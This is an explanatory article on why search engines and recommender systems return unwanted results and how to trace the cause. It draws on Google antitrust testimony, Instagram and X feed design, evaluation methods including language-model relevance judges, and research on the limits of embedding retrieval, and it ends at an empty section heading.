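# When search and recommendation systems return what users do not want: finding the cause

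## What ranking systems predict and why a result can be unwanted

Search engines and recommender systems select a few items from a large collection and put them in order. A search engine works from a query the user types, while a recommender system works from the user's past behaviour and present situation, which *Recommender Systems* (Castells and Jannach, 2023) describes as an implicit query. Web search, shopping sites, video services and social feeds all depend on such ranking, as do less visible features. For example, Instagram also ranks the comments under a post and uses machine learning to pick out important notifications, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025).

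All of these systems sometimes return results that their users do not want, and the result alone rarely shows why. The system may lack information about the person, the item or the query. The ranking model may make the same mistake whenever similar circumstances arise. Or the model may correctly predict its target, such as a click, when the user wanted something else. Each cause needs a different repair. If the target is badly chosen, collecting more data will make the model predict that target more accurately, but users will still get results they do not want.

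### An unwanted search result and an unwanted recommendation

Google Search reportedly once returned a Holocaust denier's page as the top result for the query "did the Holocaust occur". Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, recalled these reports in a conversation with an expert witness. The notes of that conversation, the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), come from the US antitrust case against Google. People who ask that question most likely want reliable history, but the denier's page passed every stage of the system.

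Google's software interprets the query, for example by reading "umass" as University of Massachusetts. Candidate retrieval then picks a manageable set of pages from the index. Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim defined the index as the titles and body text that Google has crawled (U.S. Department of Justice, *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim*, 2025). One retrieval method, RankEmbed, converts the query and each page into lists of numbers called embeddings and measures how close the two embeddings are, so a page can match a query without sharing its exact words.

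Ranking puts the candidates in order. Google combines more than 100 raw signals into one score per page. Kim named three basic signals for topicality, the relevance of a page to the query: links from other pages, the words on the page, and clicks, which historically meant how long a user stayed on the page before going back to the results. A separate quality score rates how trustworthy the page is and stays largely the same from query to query. Finally, components that Google calls twiddlers re-rank the selected results, another component determines when to show information panels and similar features, and advertisements take their own places on the page. Google sells its text ads by the click, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) noted in its remedies ruling.

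The denier's page could plausibly have ranked first on topicality, since it discusses exactly what the query asks, if the quality score had too little weight to push it down. Clicks from curious or indignant readers would have produced the same result. Nayak said only that Google changed its system so that reliable results appear first, which fits either explanation.

If someone accidentally taps a post on Explore, Instagram's page for discovering new posts, the page can fill with similar posts they don't want. Meta (2023) warned of this risk in an account of how its engineers built the system. Explore retrieves candidates from several sources at once, each of which selects hundreds of posts from billions. One source looks for posts whose embeddings are near those of posts the person has liked, saved or shared. If the accidentally tapped post enters that history, posts with embeddings near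 its own can become candidates too.

A lightweight model then ranks thousands of candidates, and a heavier model scores the best 100. Meta's engineers trained the lightweight model to predict which posts the heavier one would rank near the top, so it also reproduces the heavier model's mistakes. The final reranking removes potentially harmful posts and can keep posts by the same author from following one another. That rule would still allow a dozen near-identical posts by different authors. These stages have changed little since. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists retrieval, early-stage ranking and late-stage ranking.

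In both systems, the ranking model can only order the items that retrieval supplies. A good page or post that retrieval misses never gets a final score, however accurate the model is.

### What the score stands for

A ranking model predicts what its engineers trained it to predict. Google trained RankEmbed on search logs and scores from human raters who judge the quality of results. For most other signals, Kim said, engineers run a regression on page content, user clicks and raters' labels. Social feeds rely much more on user behaviour. According to the documentation X (2026) released with its code, the model behind the "For You" feed outputs fifteen probabilities for each post, including the probability that the user will like it, reply, watch the video, linger, mute the author or report the post.

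To order the posts, the operator has to turn these predictions into one number. Meta's formula for Explore is a weighted sum. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the predicted probabilities of a click, a like and a request to see less of such posts, and let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be their weights. Then the formula begins:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ − w₃p₃ + …

In an invented example, a click has a weight of 1, a like 4 and a request to see less −10. A post with predicted probabilities of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.005 for these actions scores 0.37, while a more sensational post with probabilities of 0.40, 0.02 and 0.02 scores 0.28. If the weight on likes falls to 1, the same probabilities give scores of 0.13 and 0.22, and the sensational post moves ahead. Weights used in practice can be very uneven. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, relays one reading of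 Twitter's 2023 documentation in which a like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered 75 retweets. Such weights favor posts that provoke arguments, since these draw many replies.

*User intent* is what the person wants from a query or visit, whether or not they have said it. *Utility* is how much a result is worth to the person on reflection. Operators can rarely observe utility directly, so they have the system predict a *proxy*, a measurable signal such as a click or watch time. The *objective* is the quantity that the operator built the system to maximize, usually a weighted sum of predicted proxies. Castells and Jannach point out that a recommender's objective can include the provider's profit as well as the consumer's benefit.

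Proxies are imperfect even when nobody means to exploit the user. A past purchase does not prove that the buyer liked the item. Nayak said that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, because clicks are easy to manipulate and are a poor proxy for a better user experience.

*Confidence* is the model's estimate of how likely its prediction or ranking is to be right about its target. People often confuse it with the prediction itself. Suppose a model gives a post a 3 percent chance of a click. If the post has been shown a million times and clicked 30,000 times, that figure is very reliable. If the post went up a minute ago, the same figure is little more than a guess. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, is separate from both prediction and confidence.

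Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in this example. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is about whether the next viewer will click. It remains even when the click rate is known exactly, so collecting more data of the same kind would not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty is about the click rate itself, and more data would remove it. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) uses "epistemic" more broadly, for anything that better data, a better-specified model or a different learning algorithm could reduce, including repeatable mistakes. The narrower sense is more useful in diagnosis, because an operator needs to know whether collecting more data will help.

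### Dividing the gap between utility and score

For a given item, let *u* be its utility to the user, *m* the true expected value of the proxy, and *f* the score that the model assigns, all on one scale. Training on a different sample of logs would have produced a somewhat different score, so let E[*f*] be the average score over all the training sets that the operator might have drawn. Then

u − f = (u − m) + (m − E[f]) + (E[f] − f)

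The equation holds because *m* and E[*f*] cancel, and it is useful for its separate terms. The difference *u* − *m* is **objective conflict**, the gap between the item's value to the user and what the proxy would register even if the system predicted it perfectly. The difference *m* − E[*f*] is **systematic model error**, the part of the error that remains after averaging over training sets. The difference E[*f*] − *f* is the error due to **variance**, which comes from having trained on one sample of data rather than another.

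When a system combines several proxies, *m* is the weighted sum with the true probabilities in place of the predicted ones. Badly chosen weights therefore count as objective conflict, however good the predictions are. So does a weight on revenue that moves a worse result up the page. Conflict can arise even without a greedy operator, because people often do things they would not choose on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues this with a formal model.

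Most of this comes from the classical statistical decomposition, which splits the average squared error of a prediction into irreducible noise, squared bias and variance. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) links the noise to aleatoric uncertainty, and bias and variance to epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues start from a version that earlier researchers had extended to a broad class of error measures, and they divide its variance between the choice of data and randomness in training. In these accounts, the target is given and an error is a departure from it. A ranking system needs one more term because its target may itself be wrong from the user's point of view.

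Differences between an item's score and its value to the user matter only when they change the order of results. If a model overestimates every item by the same amount, users see the same list. Suppose item A is worth 0.60 to a user and item B 0.40, but the system scores them 0.45 and 0.55 and puts B first. The invented figures below show three ways this could happen, with A's figure before B's.

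| Cause of the wrong order | u | m | E[f] | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective conflict | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| Systematic model error | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| Variance | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.55 |

The user sees the same list in each case, and the system logs the same scores, but more data would affect the cases very differently.

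Variance shrinks as the training set grows, because each sample then matters less. The problem is worst for rare queries. According to a Google document that the court cited, queries that Google sees rarely or only once make up about a third of all searches and 90 percent of distinct queries. Nayak said that RankEmbed does well on common queries but can do poorly on rare ones, although he had also testified that a later version, RankEmbedBERT, particularly helped with those. Both can be true if the older methods did even worse on rare queries. Jiménez and colleagues note that some variance remains however much data there is, because the random starting point of training also affects the result. Averaging several training runs reduces this part of the variance.

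More data may or may not reduce systematic model error. Some of this error comes from regularization, the set of techniques that stop a model from fitting the noise in a limited dataset, and it often shrinks as data accumulate. Error from flawed measurement is more likely to persist. Nayak described an early Google signal that compared how often a link appeared with how often users clicked it. For the query "currency conversion", a reasonable link in the top position drew clicks partly because of its position, though it might have been no better than the link below. If the target is the click rate that each link would earn in the same position, the signal is biased in the same direction every time, and more logs make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. A Google engineer corrected the signal by taking position into account. If Google had chosen raw clicks as the target, the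 same signal would have been accurate and the fault would have counted as objective conflict, so anyone who uses the decomposition needs to state the target first.

Objective conflict does not depend on the size of the training set. With unlimited data and a perfect model, *f* equals *m*, and the system orders items exactly by the proxy. Better prediction can make the list worse. For example, a misleading headline might have a utility of 0.30 and a true click value of 0.70, but a model that regularly underestimates such headlines scores it 0.40. Correcting the model raises the score to 0.70, which is further from the headline's utility.

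A system can therefore return an unwanted result because it was uncertain, because its objective conflicts with the user's interest, or because it was confident but wrong about its own target. An investigator who considers only the first two causes will take a confident, unwanted result as evidence of conflict, when the prediction may have been wrong.

Jiménez and colleagues showed how this happens using an ensemble, a group of separately trained neural networks whose disagreement is used to measure epistemic uncertainty. They generated data from a curve that was hard to learn in one region, where the data contained almost no noise. Regularization kept the networks from recovering the curve there, but they still made similar predictions. Estimated epistemic uncertainty therefore stayed low, and much of the ensemble's error was counted as noise in the data. The example is synthetic and involves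 no ranking, but the mechanism is general because disagreement among models cannot reveal an error they all share.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) disputes how widely the conclusion applies. It argues that uncertainty estimates can be trustworthy for particular inputs if they satisfy epistemic calibration, a stricter condition than ordinary calibration. An investigator would still have to establish that this condition holds for the queries or users in question.

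### When the request itself is ambiguous

A system can have a well-chosen objective and an accurate model and still return an unwanted result, because people can want different things when they make the same request. The court quoted a Google document on the query "us open", for which a searcher may want the golf tournament in June and live tennis scores in September. Suppose 70 percent of people who type it on some day in June want golf. Putting golf first is the best order based on the query alone, but the other 30 percent still find the wrong sport at the top.

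The decomposition covers this case if *u* is the average utility of a result to everyone who sends the same request in the same circumstances. If *U* is the result's utility to one particular person, the gap for that person is *U* − *f*, which equals (*U* − *u*) plus the three parts above. The difference *U* − *u* averages to zero over all these searchers, but it can be large for any one of them. Another million records of people typing "us open" would make the 70 percent estimate more precise without improving the results for the other 30 percent.

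This uncertainty is aleatoric only relative to the information the system has. The date separates many golf fans from tennis fans, and location separates American from British searches for "football". A clarifying question or the person's previous query might resolve much of the remaining uncertainty. Adding these new kinds of data can help even when more of the same data cannot.

Without such data, an operator can place results for several intents near the top. Nayak cautioned that this diversity needs judgement, contrasting the query "Michael Jordan" with "did the Holocaust occur". Several people share the name, so a mixed page serves more searchers. But the Holocaust question has one factual answer, and variety for its own sake could put the denier's page back among the top results.

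## Finding out what the user wanted

An investigator needs some evidence of what the user wanted before counting any result as a failure. Operators look for this evidence in ratings by hired assessors, records of user behaviour, surveys and, increasingly, labels generated by language models. These sources often conflict on the same result.

### Kinds of query and the limit on ambiguous ones

In 2002 the computer scientist Andrei Broder divided web queries into three classes by purpose. People use *navigational* queries, such as a bank's name, to reach a particular site. They use *informational* queries, such as "symptoms of anaemia", to learn something that one or more pages may contain. They use *transactional* queries to do something online, such as buy shoes or download a program.

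A query's class determines what counts as a failure. Someone who wants their bank's login page won't be helped by a good article about the bank, while several pages may answer a medical question equally well. A shoe shop's page can match a transactional query and still fail because the shoes are out of stock. *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics* (Radlinski and Craswell, 2010) cites a case from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation programme for search systems. The outcome of a comparison in that case could change when judges assumed that queries were navigational instead of informational.

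A query often doesn't show what the user wants. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics in Search Engines*, give the example of "tom cruise". An assessor would naturally give the actor's official site a high grade, but search logs may show that people who type his name are often more interested in news about him. Another example is "CCN", which could be a typo for "CNN" or what the user meant to type.

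As with "us open", even a perfect model puts the wrong site first for the minority. Suppose that 60 percent of the people who type "CCN" want CNN and 40 percent want CCN. If the model puts CNN first, 400 of every 1,000 searchers see the wrong site at the top. If it puts CCN first, 600 do. Showing CNN first 60 percent of the time and CCN first 40 percent of the time is worse than always showing CNN first, because only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of searchers then see the right site at the top, and 480 of every 1,000 see the wrong one.

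If an engine's first result disappoints 43 percent of these searchers, ranking better on the same information can therefore lower that figure by only three points. Lowering it further requires new information, such as the person's previous query. If that query pointed to the right meaning 90 percent of the time in both groups, using it to choose the first result would leave only 10 percent disappointed. A single complaint about the current query is very weak evidence of whether the model is at fault.

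### Ratings by hired assessors

Assessors follow written guidelines to grade how well a result fits a plausible reading of a query. Engineers can reuse these grades to compare many versions of a ranker. The main drawback is the labour involved. Radlinski and Craswell compared pairs of rankers from a commercial search engine, using about 12,000 queries and grades for each ranker's top ten results. About 1,000 judged queries were enough to identify the better ranker consistently in most comparisons, but very small differences required about 5,000 queries, or at least 50,000 grades at ten results per query.

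Assessors also judge results for searches that other people made. In *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard*, Oard (2023), an expert witness for the plaintiffs in the Google antitrust case, quoted warnings from internal Google documents that raters may not understand technical queries, cannot accurately judge popularity and often undervalue fresh results. One document in his slides uses the example of the query "nice pictures". On the day of an attack in Nice, most people who typed it wanted news and pictures from the French city, so a grade from the week before would have favoured the wrong results. Google could respond through Instant Glue, which aggregates users' interactions from the previous 24 hours with a delay of about ten minutes.

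Google summarizes its raters' grades in a score called IS. The version at issue in the trial covered the first five positions on the page, with weights of 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20. Nayak testified that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by roughly half a point. Google used IS to evaluate its search results, and it also trained several components besides RankEmbed on the same kind of ratings. According to Oard's slides, engineers set the parameters of a component called Navboost to maximize IS and fine-tuned two others, RankBrain and DeepRank, on IS data.

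Oard called this "teaching to the test". Google's expert, Edward Fox, had measured Google's lead over Bing at 3.92 IS points. When he retrained six Google components with less user data, the score changed by only 0.11 points, with a margin of error of 0.12. He concluded that user data explained about 3 percent of Google's lead. Oard replied that the lead was overstated, partly because Google trained on IS ratings and Bing did not. Oard was arguing one side's case, and the public version of his slides does not quantify this effect, but the warnings about raters came from Google itself.

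If raters undervalue fresh pages, for example, training on their grades pushes fresh pages down and raises the IS score. Testing on queries kept out of the training data would reveal memorization, but the grades for those queries would share the raters' bias. Only evidence from another source, such as searchers, can show that the ratings don't match what users find useful. Google's guidance described IS as "an approximation of user utility" and told staff to look at other metrics too.

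### Clicks, dwell time and the next query

Clicks cost almost nothing to collect and come from people with a real need at a particular time and place. But people click based on a title and a short preview, before reading the page, and a result's position distorts its click count, as in the "currency conversion" example.

Interleaving removes much of the position effect when engineers compare two rankers. The rankers build one list together. In each round a coin toss decides which goes first, and each then adds its highest result not yet on the list. The user sees an ordinary page of results, and the ranker that contributed more of the clicked results wins that search. Radlinski and Craswell found that 50,000 interleaved searches were about as reliable as 5,000 judged queries. The two methods also tended to rate the same ranker as better, which is evidence for both.

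Interleaving shows which of two rankers is better, but it doesn't show whether either is good. A ranker can get clicks by returning results with misleading headlines. Radlinski and Craswell also counted only searches with at least one click, so their comparison leaves out searches where people found nothing worth opening.

Dwell time, the time a person spends on a result after clicking it, adds to the evidence from the click. A quick return to the results often means disappointment, but it can also mean that the page answered the question at once. A long stay can mean interest or a tedious search for one fact. Wang, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document*, left rules such as "more than 30 seconds means useful" out of their method because researchers do not widely accept them. If the operator of a video feed trains the model to predict watch time,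 high watch time is not independent proof that the videos were worth watching.

The next query can be more informative. Someone who types "ccn" and then, seconds later, "cnn" has revealed what they wanted, and the operator gets this label without having to ask for it. But people also change their query because they learned a better term from the first results or moved on to another question.

Abandonment, leaving the page without a click, is harder to interpret because the user may have found the answer on the results page. Radlinski and Craswell cite earlier work on a collection of academic articles in which abandonment, time to first click and the rank of clicks did not reliably reflect even large differences in ranking quality. An investigator can use these signals to find searches worth inspecting, but their totals are a poor measure of how many searches failed.

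### Asking users

In a survey, users can give their opinion of a single item while the experience is fresh, for example by saying whether a video was worth watching. They state their preferences directly, whereas behaviour can only suggest them. But questions interrupt people, few may answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Auditors have used such surveys to compare what feeds show with what users say they want.

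People also rate the same item inconsistently. In a 2016 experiment described in *Neuroscientific User Models* (2018), Jasberg and Sizov had 67 people watch film and television trailers and rate five of them in five successive rounds, with five other trailers as distractions. They reported that 35 percent of the 1,675 ratings came from people who rated a trailer the same way every time, 50 percent from people who gave it two different ratings, and 15 percent from people who gave it three or more. Their other account of the experiment applies these percentages to users instead of ratings, so it is unclear which they describe. *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017) reports even less consistency in repeated trailer ratings, with only 27 percent of users giving constant ratings and 49 percent giving the same item three or more different ones. The 2016 rounds were close together, so changes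 in taste are unlikely to explain the differences.

This inconsistency limits how accurate any system can appear. Let *X* be the rating a person gives on one occasion, with mean μ and variance σ² over repeated occasions, and let π be the system's prediction. The expected squared error is

E[(X − π)²] = σ² + (μ − π)²

The best possible prediction π is the user's mean rating μ, which leaves an error of σ², the variance of the ratings. If someone gives a film three stars half the time and four stars the other half, the mean is 3.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the best prediction misses every rating by half a star. Researchers call this lower limit on error the magic barrier. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* describes a study that aimed to estimate it with users of a commercial film site.

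The limit applies to what a test can show. In this example, averaging four independent answers from the same person would cut the typical error from 0.5 to 0.25 stars without any change to the recommender.

Noise in the ratings can also reverse a comparison between recommenders. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error*, scored three simple predictors against each round of trailer ratings. The people and trailers stayed the same, but the order of the predictors varied, and one of them could come out best or worst. In their simulations, it took at least 2,500 ratings to bring the chance of wrongly ranking two accurate recommenders below 5 percent when their average error differed by 10 percent. A single low rating is therefore weak evidence of a bad recommendation.

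Later regret comes closest to utility, because people have had time to reflect. An operator can ask users about regret the next day or a month later, or look for signs such as a returned purchase, a deleted app or an unfollowed account. This evidence arrives too late for quick tests, and memory is selective. Someone who regrets an evening on a video feed may not remember which videos were responsible. A buyer may also regret a good product because its price fell the following week.

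### Relevance labels written by language models

A language model can grade results in place of a human assessor if engineers give it the query, the text of a result and a grading scale. This costs far less than human labour. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) explains how Pinterest uses such grades to evaluate experiments. Its engineers compare the same queries under the old and new rankers, and have a model grade the top 25 results from 1 to 5. They add up the grades, giving less weight to lower positions, and divide by the total for a page of perfect results.

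Most validation studies compare these labels with assessors' grades. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that in these studies language models have performed about as well as TREC judges and better than crowd workers, and have ranked competing search systems in much the same order as human labels. Agreement on individual results is weaker. *TRUE* (2025) found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.20 to 0.45, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The system rankings can still match because errors on individual results partly cancel when averaged over many queries.

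Errors in the same direction do not cancel out. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of a specialized Brazilian Portuguese collection, found that language models graded relevance too generously. Their labels were adequate for comparing systems on measures that emphasize the top positions, but not on the share of relevant documents among the first ten. A generous judge will also miss some of the bad results an investigator is looking for.

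Two further problems affect operators with mature systems. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that an LLM judge's rankings can correlate highly with human rankings overall even if it can't tell the best systems apart. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) warns that a document's text can mislead the model that grades it, which matters wherever sellers or publishers write the text. The same paper notes that human assessors are inconsistent too.

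Agreement with assessors does not establish agreement with users. Wang and colleagues, from Renmin University and Baidu, tested this directly on data from a laboratory study in which 25 people carried out search tasks and rated the usefulness of the pages they had clicked. The researchers compared three sets of labels with these ratings on a four-level scale:

| Source of the label | Correlation with users' ratings | Cohen's kappa | Average error, in levels |
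|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors grading relevance | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.02 |
| Assessors grading usefulness | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, given context and behaviour | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was slightly ahead of the assessors' usefulness grades on two measures and behind them on the third. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in users' ratings. The model also received a description of the search task, which a live search engine would not have. Its input included click order and reading times as well, so its labels can be ambiguous in the same ways as dwell time.

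More recent work has not overturned these findings. In *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation*, Dewan, Gautam and colleagues (2025) had a language model derive grading rules from users' ratings and behaviour. They report better results than earlier methods, but still describe labels from models without these rules as "moderate". The paper, which appeared at a conference in July 2026, uses two of the datasets that Wang and colleagues used, so the two studies are not fully independent. Some versions of the method also use people's own satisfaction ratings, which deployed systems may lack. Both studies cover only clicked pages, so they cannot show whether a model would recognize a useful page that the person did not click.

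Recommendations need more context, because two people can reasonably want different things from the same page. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) argues that judging items without evidence about the particular user amplifies noise and favors popular items, so its method gives the model evidence of that user's tastes. *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (2026) found that improvements in a model's relevance scores generally went with increases in clicks and purchases in live tests. The correlation was weaker for retrieval methods that relied on past engagement. Clicks and purchases don't establish that users got what they wanted, though, because a purchase can still disappoint.

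Language-model labels can become training targets too. *Scaling Search Relevance* (2026) describes how engineers added them to the training data for App Store search. In a worldwide live test, the share of search sessions with at least one download rose by 0.24 percent, with the largest gains on rare queries. The engineers judged the new ranker by downloads rather than by the labels that had trained it, though downloads do not show whether people kept the apps.

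### Choosing measures for a search engine, a shop and a feed

Assessor ratings are a sensible starting point for a search engine if engineers keep a set of queries out of training and record when each grade was given. Ambiguous queries need a grade for each plausible meaning and an estimate of how many people intend it. Interleaving can then show whether real searchers prefer the ranker that the assessors' grades favored. Language models can grade results for rare queries if someone regularly compares a sample of those grades with ratings from the people who made the searches. A quick second query is most useful as evidence of what the user wanted in navigational searches, where it often names the site.

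A shop can observe more of the outcome, including which purchases customers keep. Kept purchases are better evidence than clicks or sales alone, and a short survey after delivery can distinguish a poor recommendation from a damaged parcel. Returns understate regret for cheap items because people may not bother to send them back. Relevance grades remain useful for product searches that end without a sale, since the cause may be price or stock rather than the ranking.

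A feed has no query for an assessor to interpret, so its users have to be the main source of evidence about what they wanted. The operator can ask users about a random sample of the items it showed them, including those they skipped, and ask some of the same users about the whole visit a day later. Repeating a few questions would show how much of the disagreement among answers is noise. Watch time and clicks can help explain the answers but should not replace them if the feed's model already predicts those signals.

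## Tracing an unwanted search result to its cause

An investigator who knows which document a searcher wanted can trace it through the search engine to find where it dropped out. This requires the engine's logs, or at least a way to rerun the query on the same index with the same models. The document may be a web page, a product listing or a single passage. If several documents would have satisfied the searcher, the investigator can trace any one of them.

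### Four questions about a failed query

The investigator asks these questions in order and stops at the first stage that lost the document:

1. Is a wanted document in the index?
2. Did retrieval put it among the candidates?
3. Did the ranker place it too low?
4. Did something inserted later displace it?

Looking up the document's address only partly answers the first question, because the engine may have stored last month's version of the page or failed to read the table that contains the answer. The investigator should also check the stored text. If the document is missing from the index, the cause is a lack of information about the item.

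For the second question, the investigator reruns retrieval with a longer candidate list. If the engine normally keeps 100 candidates and the document comes 140th, a slightly longer list would have included it. If it comes 40,000th, the retrieval model has scored it far too low. The investigator can also search for a sentence copied from the document. If that search finds it, the engine can retrieve the document but has trouble matching it to the searcher's own words.

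If the document was a candidate, the ranker's scores show which results ranked above it. A low score for a new page with few clicks suggests that the ranker had too little information. If pages of the same kind score too low even after years of clicks, systematic model error is more likely. The ranker may also have predicted its target correctly, in which case the objective is at fault.

The investigator answers the last question by comparing the ranker's order with the page the searcher saw. Re-ranking rules, information panels and advertisements can all push a good result down, and switching them off one at a time shows which did.

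The table works an invented random sample of 100 failed queries through the procedure.

| Where the trace stopped | Failed queries (invented) |
|---|---|
| No wanted document in the index | 15 |
| In the index, but not among the candidates | 38 |
| Among the candidates, but too low in the ranking | 30 |
| High in the ranking, but displaced later | 12 |
| Near the top of the page the searcher saw | 5 |

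A perfect ranker would fix at most 30 of these failures, because in 53 of them it never received a wanted document. In the remaining five, the engine showed a wanted document, so the investigator probably misjudged what the searcher wanted, perhaps because the query was ambiguous.

An early failure can hide a later one. If the ranker puts a wanted document near the top 80 percent of the time when it receives one, repairing retrieval completely would fix about 30 of the 38 queries in the second row and move the other 8 to the third. The sample is also too small to establish that retrieval loses more documents than ranking does, because the margin of error on the 38 is almost ten points either way.

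The same reasoning limits success across all queries, including those that don't fail. Let *r* be the share of queries for which retrieval finds a wanted document, and let *s* be the share of those for which the ranker then places it near the top. If nothing displaces it later,

success rate = r × s

With *r* at 60 percent, even a perfect ranker succeeds only 60 percent of the time, and one with *s* at 80 percent succeeds 48 percent of the time. Raising *r* to 80 percent increases the imperfect ranker's success rate to 64 percent, more than the perfect ranker could achieve with *r* at 60 percent. The gain would be smaller if the newly found documents were harder to rank.

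### How retrieval by embeddings works

Many retrieval failures come from the way engines match queries to documents by their embeddings. An encoder, usually a neural network adapted from a language model, turns each query or document into an embedding, a vector that often has about 1,000 to 4,000 numbers. Engineers encode every document in advance and store the embeddings. When a query arrives, the engine encodes it and looks for the documents whose vectors score highest with it. A common score is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. For example, a query with the vector (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 with a document at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.28 with one at (0.8, −0.6).

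Training moves the vectors of queries and their matching documents closer together and pushes other pairs apart. A search for "spectacles" can then find a page about glasses that BM25 would miss, because BM25, an older method, scores documents by the words they share with the query. But the encoder compresses each document into one vector before any query arrives, and it can lose a detail that someone later searches for.

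Multi-vector retrievers keep more detail by storing a vector for each token, which is roughly a word or part of a word. They match every query token to its most similar document token and add up the similarities. Storage grows with the length of the text, and scoring also takes more computation (*NeoMME*, 2026). A cross-encoder compares a query and a document more closely by processing them together. This can't be done in advance, so engineers use cross-encoders only to rerank a short list of candidates.

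### What the number of dimensions limits

An embedding's dimension is how many numbers it contains. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked whether this dimension limits which documents a search engine can return together. Suppose three documents each have a one-number embedding, with A at −1, B at 0 and C at 1. Any positive query ranks them C, B, A, and any negative query ranks them A, B, C, so no query can put both A and C in the top two. With two numbers per document, the three can form a triangle around the origin, and a query that points between any two of them retrieves that pair.

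The general argument uses a table of relevance judgments with a row for each query and a column for each document. Each entry is +1 if the document is relevant and −1 if it is not. If embeddings have *d* dimensions, the table of their dot products has a rank of at most *d*, where rank is the largest number of rows none of which is a combination of the others. If the engine returns every document with a positive dot product, it gets every query right only when each dot product has the same sign as its judgment. The *sign rank* of the judgments is the smallest rank of any table with that pattern of signs, so no model with fewer dimensions than the sign rank can get every query right, however engineers train it. Letting each query have its own cut-off reduces the number of dimensions needed by at most one. For any fixed number of dimensions, some tables have a sign rank too high for embeddings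 to match all their judgments.

This limit is weak when each query has only a few relevant documents. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) cites an older theorem that the sign rank is at most 2*k* + 1 if no query has more than *k* relevant documents. With two relevant documents per query, five dimensions are enough for a collection of any size. Weller and colleagues acknowledged in a later version of their paper that this bound depends only on *k*.

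Five dimensions would not work in practice, because relevant and irrelevant documents could have almost equal scores. For 46 documents, the five-dimensional construction guarantees a gap of only about one hundred-millionth on either side of zero, which ordinary rounding could erase. But Bangachev and colleagues also proved that a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log *n*, where *n* is the number of documents, is enough for nearly the widest possible gap. For a fixed *k*, this number only about doubles when the collection grows from 50,000 documents to 5 billion.

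To test real models, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short documents that each list things an invented person likes. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two documents are relevant. These relevant documents all come from the same set of 46, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair. They measured recall at 100, the share of a query's relevant documents that appear in the first 100 results.

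| Retriever | Type | Recall at 100 on LIMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | Single vector | 4.8% |
| Gemini Embedding | Single vector | 10.0% |
| Promptriever | Single vector | 18.9% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | Multi-vector | 54.8% |
| BM25 | Shared words | 93.6% |

BM25 does well partly because the relevant documents repeat the query's words. When the researchers replaced those words with synonyms in a 46-document version of LIMIT, BM25's score fell by more than 89 percent and Qwen3's by 38.9 percent.

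The low scores for single vectors don't show that the models have too few dimensions. When Weller and colleagues directly optimized the vectors for the 46 documents in the small version of LIMIT, 12 dimensions were enough, yet models with as many as 4,096 could not solve it. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) concluded in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that dimension alone can't explain the failures. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't imply that LIMIT itself needs many dimensions.

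To locate the problem more precisely, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept each collection's document vectors fixed and used the known answers to search for the best possible vector for each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, the query vectors they found achieved an average recall of at least 95 percent, while real query encoders rarely exceeded 50 percent. The 95 percent figure is an optimistic ceiling, because an encoder has to produce its vector without seeing the answers, but it shows that the stored document vectors were usually good enough.

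Some newer retrievers have overcome the problem on LIMIT. Wikum and colleagues trained GTE-ModernColBERT on some of LIMIT's queries and tested it on the others. It found 99.8 percent of the relevant documents in its top two results, compared with 23.1 percent in Weller and colleagues' test, which used the model without that training. A single-vector Qwen3 model with the same training learned its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8 percent of the relevant documents for new queries.

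The failure is better described as a systematic model error of single-vector encoders than as a lack of information. A model that memorizes its training queries often needs more of them, but the multi-vector model learned the task from the same examples, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given the text of the 46 documents. More training might still reduce the failure, though perhaps slowly. Wikum and colleagues constructed an artificial task that a small network could solve perfectly, but on which a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance.

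### Negation and exclusion

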